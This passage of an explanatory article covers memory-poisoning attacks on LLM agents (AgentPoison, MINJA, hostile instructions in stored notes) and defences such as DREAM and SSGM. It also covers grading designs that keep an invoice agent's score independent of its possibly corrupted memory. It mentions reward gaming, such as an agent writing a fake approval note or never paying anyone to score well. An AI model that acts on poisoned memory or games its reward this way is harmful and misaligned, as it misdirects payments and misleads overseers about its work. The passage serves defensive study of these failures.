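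SSGM was untested when Lam and colleagues published it. They call it a conceptual architecture and leave three hypotheses to later experiments: that it limits drift over more than 100 turns, that access limits reduce attacks between users without harming the agent's work, and that contradiction checks slow down writes to memory. They also expect strict checks to block some real changes. If the old approval limit of 100,000 were a protected fact, the gate would reject the notice that cut it to 50,000.

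### Weakening suspect entries

Tracing and rollback start from an entry known to be bad. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DREAM, a repair method for stores where nobody knows which entries are poisoned. Like LUCID, DREAM leaves suspect entries in the store. It multiplies each entry's similarity to a query by a weight between 0 and 1, so an entry with a weight near zero almost never reaches the agent.

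To find suspects, DREAM adds a little random noise to the list of numbers that represents each entry's meaning. It then scores how well the entry holds up, on the theory that poisoned entries are more fragile. It flags entries that score more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average, and repeated flags raise an entry's suspicion score $s$. The entry's weight $w$ then shrinks:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w\,e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0(1 + ks)(1 - c)$$

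The constants $\lambda_0$ and $k$ set how fast the weight falls, and $c$ measures how often the entry has featured in successful tasks. With the paper's settings for the health-record agent ($\lambda_0 = 0.4$, $k = 10$) and a suspicion score of 0.5, one round cuts the weight from 1 to 0.09 if $c$ is 0, but only to 0.79 if $c$ is 0.9. A high $c$ protects unusual entries that have proved useful, but it could also protect the false account number if the agent had counted its payments to that account as successes.

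Liu and colleagues tested DREAM against AgentPoison and MINJA on questions about intensive-care records (eICU) and on general questions that take several steps to answer (StrategyQA). The table gives the results with GPT-5.4-mini. A-MemGuard, an earlier defence, compares the reasoning that each retrieved memory leads to and filters out memories that lead to reasoning inconsistent with the rest.

| Attack and task | No defence: attack success | Accuracy | A-MemGuard: attack success | Accuracy | DREAM: attack success | Accuracy |
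|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU | 100% | 70.8% | 65.2% | 73.9% | 2.1% | 85.0% |
| AgentPoison, StrategyQA | 60.0% | 26.2% | 7.0% | 47.0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| MINJA, eICU | 90.7% | 69.5% | 14.4% | 58.3% | 1.6% | 77.0% |
| MINJA, StrategyQA | 90.8% | 28.5% | 68.6% | 20.4% | 12.0% | 58.4% |

DREAM also used 53 per cent less time and 38 per cent fewer tokens than A-MemGuard to answer ten queries. But in the last row of the table, an LLM that audited the retrieved memories did better, stopping every attack. With a different search method, accuracy on StrategyQA under AgentPoison was 36.5 per cent with DREAM, 34.4 per cent with no defence and 50.5 per cent with a small trained classifier.

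The results are more convincing than the explanation for them. DREAM's fragility score adds up three signals that Liu and colleagues describe as complementary, but the one they call semantic coherence adds no new information, because it is calculated entirely from the first signal, the similarity between an entry before and after the noise. Because the cut-off is relative, DREAM would also flag entries in a clean store, about 21 per cent in each round if the scores followed a bell curve. An entry's suspicion halves whenever it passes, which should spare most of these entries.

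The results also depend on the settings. The noise level was 0.05 for the health-record agent and 0.30 for the StrategyQA agent, and some poor settings cut accuracy on StrategyQA from 61 per cent to between 32 and 38 per cent. A firm that doesn't know which of its entries are poisoned would have trouble finding the right settings.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the probe could write entries that stay stable under noise. They consider this unlikely because it would take a stronger attacker than current research assumes, and they didn't test it. But an attacker who tunes text on local copies of an agent, as Zang and colleagues did, could add a published defence such as DREAM or AM-Sentry to those copies and tune the text against it too.

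## How to limit the memory that a score can read

Filters and repairs reduce the number of bad entries in a memory store, but some will remain, along with many harmless ones that are irrelevant to the task. A firm can let the agent use the whole store and still base the score on much less of it. The invoice agent may need a record that a supplier prefers email, but a grader doesn't need that record to decide whether a payment was allowed.

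### Five designs

| Design | What the score reads | What it ignores | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the result | The outcome, such as the finished ledger | The agent's notes and how it reached the outcome | Passes a correct payment that nobody approved |
| Short list of typed fields | A few named facts, each with a fixed set of possible values | Everything else | Misses a fact that nobody put on the list |
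| Compact state tested for lost decisions | A short record computed from the history | Details whose removal did little harm in tests | Loses a detail that matters only in rare cases |
| Frozen memory | One recorded version of the memory store | Later changes to the store | Relies on an outdated or poisoned entry |
| Memory for reviewers only | No memory, though people can inspect it | Whatever the reviewers find | Gives full marks to an agent with poisoned notes |

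Checking the result is enough when only the result matters, such as whether the right amount reached the right account.

Agents are easier to compare when they are all graded against the same frozen copy of memory. An LLM judge that took the payment limit from each agent's own notes could apply different limits to two agents, but it would apply the same limit to both if it read a copy of the store saved on 1 June. The judge would still read many irrelevant entries, though, and any errors in the store on that date would remain in the copy. The rules can also change after 1 June, so the firm should record which copy it used for each score and regrade the affected payments when it finds an error.

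Showing memory only to reviewers is a good way to catch problems that haven't yet affected the work. In MemoryDojo, agents passed most checks on their tasks while their memory held hostile instructions. A reviewer who read the notes could find such an instruction and have it removed without changing the grade for a correct payment. But the grade would depend on memory if the same reviewers also graded the payments and marked an agent down for untidy notes.

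### Keeping the agent successful with less history

The compact state in the table needs a test for what it can safely leave out. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, developed one for the information an agent reads. Many agents read their whole history before every action. In this method, an ordinary Python program $\phi$ replaces the history with a short state and updates it after each step:

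$$s_t = \phi(s_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the new observation and $a_{t-1}$ is the agent's last action. For a task to find and move an object, the program keeps the agent's location, the places it has searched, what it is holding and its current phase of the task. The program then discards the original text.

A strict test would require the agent to behave just as it did with the full history. Chittepu and colleagues consider this unnecessary, because there are often several ways to complete a task. They require only that the agent remain about as successful, which they call outcome preservation:

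$$\max_\phi \; J(\pi \circ \phi) - \lambda T(\phi)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad J(\pi \circ \phi) \geq (1-\epsilon)\,J(\pi_{\text{full}}), \qquad T(\phi) < T(\phi_{\text{naive}})$$

$J$ is the success rate, $\pi \circ \phi$ is the agent working from the compact state, and $\pi_{\text{full}}$ is the same agent with its full history. $T$ is the average number of tokens the agent reads per step, and $\phi_{\text{naive}}$ is a simple starting program that accumulates the history. The experiments set $\epsilon$ to 0.10, so an agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks with its full history must succeed on at least 72 per cent with the compact state. They set $\lambda$ to 0.0005, so above that minimum, a gain of one percentage point in the success rate offsets reading 20 more tokens per step.

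An LLM searched for such programs by writing candidates and revising them. When a candidate failed, the LLM used runs with the full history to work out what the candidate had lost. The researchers repeated the search for ten kinds of task, six from the household benchmark ALFWorld and four from ScienceWorld. The LLM's first attempt met both constraints in only two of the ten.

Over three runs on 254 tasks that the search hadn't used, agents succeeded on 81.9 per cent with the final programs' compact state and 80.2 per cent with the full history (95 per cent interval for the difference: −1.8 to +5.3 points). The compact state cut the text they read by up to 71 per cent in ALFWorld and 57 per cent in ScienceWorld. Agents that instead read a similar amount of their most recent history succeeded on 71.9 per cent, so it mattered what the program kept as well as how much. But for two kinds of task,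 the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps, which saved little or no text.

Chittepu and colleagues then hid one group of fields at a time from the agent. Hiding its progress through the task lowered success by 36.1 points, and hiding the places it had searched lowered it by 29.1. Hiding the goal made no measurable difference, because the prompt already stated it. In cleaning tasks, success fell from 73 to 4 per cent when the agent couldn't see which objects were already clean. It kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps. The agent had never named this field in its reasoning or actions, so how often an agent mentions a fact is a poor guide to whether it needs that fact.

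These results show that an agent can often work from much less history, but its average success can stay high even after it loses a rare rule. Suppose an approval rule decides one invoice in 50. An agent that has lost the rule gets all of those invoices wrong, so its success rate falls by 2 points, well within the 10 per cent allowance. Under the objective above, dropping the rule is worthwhile if it saves more than 40 tokens per step. If the rule decides only one invoice in 200, a saving of more than 10 tokens per step is enough.

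The search may not detect the loss. It scored each ALFWorld program on 12 training tasks, and a rule that matters in one task in 50 has a 78 per cent chance of not mattering in any of the 12. A firm that used this method would need a separate test for every rule the agent must not break.

The compact state also depends on the model. When Chittepu and colleagues gave the ALFWorld programs to Qwen-3.5-397B without repeating the search, its overall success rate fell by only 1.5 points. On tasks that require examining an object under a lamp, the rate fell from 95 to 84 per cent, a difference of two tasks out of 19. They recommend a new search whenever the model changes, because one model may need information that another can infer.

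### Measuring memory by the decisions it loses

Rate-distortion theory studies how much a message loses when you compress it to a given size. For a photograph, the loss might be the visible difference from the original. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) applies the theory to agent memory, but measures the loss by how much worse the agent's decisions become.

Let $\mu_q(h,a)$ be the expected reward for action $a$ when the agent faces query $q$ after history $h$. The loss from choosing $a$ instead of the best action is:

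$$\Delta_q(h,a) = \max_{a'} \mu_q(h,a') - \mu_q(h,a)$$

Suppose the agent can distinguish only $K$ memory states. An encoder $g$ assigns each history to one of them, and a rule $\pi$ chooses one action for each state. The smallest worst-case loss that any such memory can achieve is:

$$\epsilon^*(K) = \min_{g,\pi}\,\max_h\,\Delta_q\big(h,\pi(g(h))\big)$$

A set of histories can share one memory state with a loss of at most $\epsilon$ if and only if some single action loses at most $\epsilon$ after every one of them. The agent can then forget which of these histories occurred, even if they look different.

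For example, take an invoice that is 400 euros over the purchase order, with these hypothetical rewards:

| What happened before | Pay | Hold | Ask the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager approved this payment | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Nobody approved it | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

An agent that always asks loses only 0.1 in either case. If the firm accepts that loss, the agent doesn't need to remember whether the manager approved the payment.

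If the agent pays, the correct score is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so any score that treats the cases alike will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. A memory can therefore hold enough information to choose actions but too little to grade them. Histories can share a scored state only if they lead to nearly the same score for every action that the grader may have to judge. Older work on state abstraction makes a similar distinction. As Chittepu and colleagues explain, some abstractions preserve the value of every action, while weaker ones preserve only the action that a policy chooses.

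Comparing histories in pairs isn't enough to find a safe grouping. With three histories, each pair may share a suitable action even though no single action suits all three. The paper proves that deciding whether $K$ states can keep the loss below a given level is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Its practical system, DeMem, keeps histories together until the data show that they need different actions, then separates them. This avoids a search for the best grouping. On LoCoMo, the test of recall from past conversations, DeMem scored 0.911 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.920 with GPT-4.1-mini. The next-best system, Mnemis, scored 0.888 and 0.906. The reported standard deviations are about 0.04, larger than either gap, so DeMem's lead is uncertain.

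The evidence against grouping memories by their descriptions is stronger. With the same limit on what the agent could read, DeMem recovered 83 per cent of the evidence needed for the answers, while a search by description recovered 66 per cent. How similar the descriptions were correlated only weakly (0.103) with whether the memories were compatible as evidence. This fits the invoice example, where the agent's summaries with and without the 50-euro limit look similar but lead to opposite decisions about a 400-euro difference.

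DeMem's mathematical guarantee is hard to use in practice because it relies on trying each action many times in each situation. With 100 situations, three actions, ten million decisions, a resolution of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 34,000 trials of each action in each situation. The version for conversations uses a simpler test of whether answers conflict. On LoCoMo, this test led to a split in 4.6 per cent of cases, and 85 per cent of the splits agreed with human-checked or other reference annotations.

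### Fields that the environment can supply

A short list of fields takes less work to build than a tested compact state, because its designer just chooses what to include. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such lists to train agents. Like GiGPO, TRCA compares actions that agents took in similar situations, but it doesn't require the text on the screen to match exactly. In the shopping benchmark WebShop, it compares the type of page, the product, its attributes, the options selected and the stage of navigation. In ALFWorld, it uses the task's conditions, the state and location of objects, what the agent is holding and the stage of the task. Software takes all of these from the environment, not from the agent's account.

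TRCA also rewards single steps. Before training, an LLM writes 15 yes-or-no rules for each benchmark. Five detect useful new information, five detect progress on the task, and five detect invalid actions. During training, ordinary software applies the rules to what it can observe before and after each action. If the evidence is missing or unclear, the rule counts as not met. The environment still determines whether the agent completed the task.

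The reward uses a small amount of history. For each of the ten positive rules, software records whether the agent has already met it. At the default setting, the agent earns a rule's full weight the first time it meets the rule, and a fifth of that when it meets the rule again. An agent therefore gains little by looking at the same product repeatedly.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, TRCA succeeded on 92.0 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 78.4 per cent of WebShop tasks, against 86.7 and 65.0 per cent for GiGPO in the same experiments. Removing either part of the step reward lowered success. But Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the fields used to match situations, so the results don't show how much those fields contributed.

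The fields may also omit history that affects the reward. Suppose two agents open the same product description, but one has already seen the product's colour elsewhere. The rule for finding the colour gives that agent only a fifth of the credit. If TRCA compares the two steps, it rates the same action higher in one run than in the other because of what happened earlier. The navigation stage may separate some of these cases. But the fields don't include the agent's notes, so they wouldn't separate the invoice agents with good notes from those with bad ones. Mixing those agents caused the false credit in the six-run example.

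### When the score needs history

Some criteria can't be judged without history. A ledger may show that the agent paid 30,000 euros, but not whether the manager approved the payment before or after it left. Two payments of 30,000 euros in the same month can each fall below a monthly limit of 50,000, but the second one takes the total over it. A score that reads only the current invoice and the payment would be wrong in both cases.

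Nobody can list in advance every instruction that may turn out to matter, and "don't pay until I confirm" may appear only in a chat. This is a good reason not to score the result alone, but a score can use the chat and other records without reading the agent's memory. The approval system records what the manager approved whether or not the agent remembers it, and the original chat is better evidence than the agent's summary of it. A firm can usually say which past events matter for routine payments, but a grader may need the whole conversation for open-ended work such as research, where people add requirements as they go.

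A reward machine carries only those events forward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The machine has a finite set of states and begins in one of them. After each step, a labelling function $L$ reports which relevant events have just occurred. In the simple version, those events and the current machine state $u_t$ determine the next state and the reward:

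$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u\big(u_t, L(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big), \qquad r_{t+1} = \delta_r\big(u_t, L(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big)$$

In one example, an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. Arriving at the office earns a reward only if the agent already has the coffee, so the machine has to record that the agent collected the coffee, but not the route the agent took.

For an invoice above the limit, the machine could start in the "waiting" state and move to "approved" when the manager approves the payment. Paying in the "approved" state scores 1, and paying in the "waiting" state scores 0. Either payment ends the run, so a later approval can't change the score.

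A reward machine can also count. If the firm allows three freight exceptions per supplier each quarter, the machine needs a state for each count from zero to three and a final state for a breach. A hundred invoices, each with or without an exception, have $2^{100}$ possible histories, but these five states are enough to apply the rule. If the environment's state $s$ has the Markov property, so does the pair $(s,u)$, where $u$ is the machine's state, and this includes the reward.

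The designer still has to know which events matter, and the labelling function has to detect them correctly. If it accepts a note saying that the manager approved a payment as proof of the approval, the agent can earn the reward by writing the note. TRCA's record of rules already met works much like a small reward machine with ten flags that stay on once they are set.

### A score for the invoice agent

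Suppose the invoice agent's memory store has 20 yes-or-no entries, and the firm wants to score whether each payment was allowed. The agent can go on using all 20. The score reads the payment itself and three fields, each of which records the position at the moment the money left:

| Field | What it records | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, $A$ | Whether an authorised person had approved this amount to this account | The approval system |
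| Supplier identity, $I$ | Whether the account belonged to the supplier named on the invoice | The official supplier record |
| Limit passed, $L$ | Whether the payment exceeded the limit then in force, counting earlier spending where the rule requires it | The approval table and the ledger |

The agent must not be able to edit any of these records. Otherwise they would be no more trustworthy than its notes.

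With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score for making a payment is:

$$R_{\text{pay}} = I \times \big[1 - L(1-A)\big]$$

Paying the invoice scores 1 if the supplier's identity is right and the amount is either within the limit or approved. Three of the eight combinations of values meet this condition. Holding the invoice should get the opposite score, $1 - R_{\text{pay}}$, or an agent could score well by never paying anyone.

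Using three fields instead of 20 entries reduces the number of combinations from $2^{20}$, more than a million, to $2^3 = 8$. At 100 invoices a day, the firm would average 100 invoices per combination after eight days, although some combinations would be much rarer. The three fields are a sufficient statistic for this rule because the rest of the history can't change the score.

Now suppose the third summary has dropped the 50-euro limit from the agent's notes, and the agent pays an invoice that is 400 euros over the purchase order. The supplier is genuine, the payment exceeds the limit and nobody approved it, so the score is 1 × [1 − 1 × (1 − 0)] = 0. The score would still be 0 if the notes contained a limit of 500 euros or a false record of the manager's approval.

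Missing records need their own value. TRCA treats missing evidence as "no", which would be cautious for approval and identity but dangerous for the limit, where "no" means that the payment was within the limit. If the approval table is unavailable, the software should record the field as unknown and send the payment to a person for grading. It should also save the version of every record it used, so that the firm can recalculate the score if a record turns out to be wrong.

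The list may still be too short. If the agent pays the same invoice twice, both payments could score 1, because none of the three fields records whether the firm had already paid. Adding a field for this would raise the number of combinations to 16. The firm could find such gaps by asking reviewers to look for bad payments that scored well.

The firm can use this score to grade or reward payments, but not to forecast the agent's later work, because that work also depends on the rest of the agent's notes. The firm needs other evidence to decide whether an agent can work without review.

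### Two tests for a brittle score

A firm can test for both kinds of brittleness. In the first test, it changes irrelevant memory and leaves everything else the same, including the agent's actions, the payment and the official records. It might add a note that the supplier prefers email, reword a note about office hours or delete an old greeting. If $S$ is the original score of a payment and $S'$ its score after the edit, the average change over $n$ payments is:

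$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |S_i - S_i'|$$

For the three-field score, this should be exactly zero. Any other result means the agent's notes affect the score by some route the designer missed.

A test of an LLM judge needs a baseline, because the judge's grades can vary even when the records don't change. Suppose a judge grades 200 payments as pass or fail. Grading the same records again changes 6 verdicts (3 per cent), while grading them after irrelevant edits to the agent's notes changes 30 (15 per cent), so the edits account for about 12 percentage points. The testers have to keep the agent's actions fixed. If they ran the agent again with the edited notes, it might make different payments, and a change in the score would then be justified.

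In the second test, the firm changes relevant history, keeps the final payment the same and checks that the score responds correctly. The firm could remove the manager's approval, move it to an hour after the payment, lower the limit or replace the supplier's official account number. It should make these changes in a copy of the records.

With three yes-or-no fields, 12 pairs of combinations differ in exactly one field. The score for paying should differ in five of these pairs and stay the same in the other seven. For example, removing the approval should change the score for a payment over the limit, but not for a payment within the limit. The firm can check all 12 pairs in a few seconds.

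A score has to pass both tests. A score that gave every payment a 1 would pass the first, and one that changed whenever anything in the record changed would detect every relevant edit in the second. For an LLM judge, the firm can report the two results together, because telling the judge to ignore the agent's notes may also make it overlook a genuine approval.

### Why the agent can still be unsafe

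Limiting the memory that a score can read doesn't limit what the agent reads, so a poisoned note can still lead the agent to send money to an attacker. A score of 0 after the payment won't recover the money. The note may not affect the score at all until an invoice arrives that triggers it.

Training on such a score may not remove the note either. If the note never affects a payment during training, an agent that keeps it scores as well as one that deletes it. The three fields also don't cover the agent's other actions, such as the emails it sends.

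The firm can use the same fields both to block a payment before it leaves and to score it afterwards. The block would hold the 400-euro payment until the manager approved it. But an error in those fields would then affect both the block and the score. If an attacker persuaded a clerk to put a false account number in the official supplier record, the software would allow the payment and the score would be 1. To catch this, the firm would need evidence from outside those records. For example, it could phone a sample of suppliers on the numbers in their signed contracts and ask whether the money arrived.
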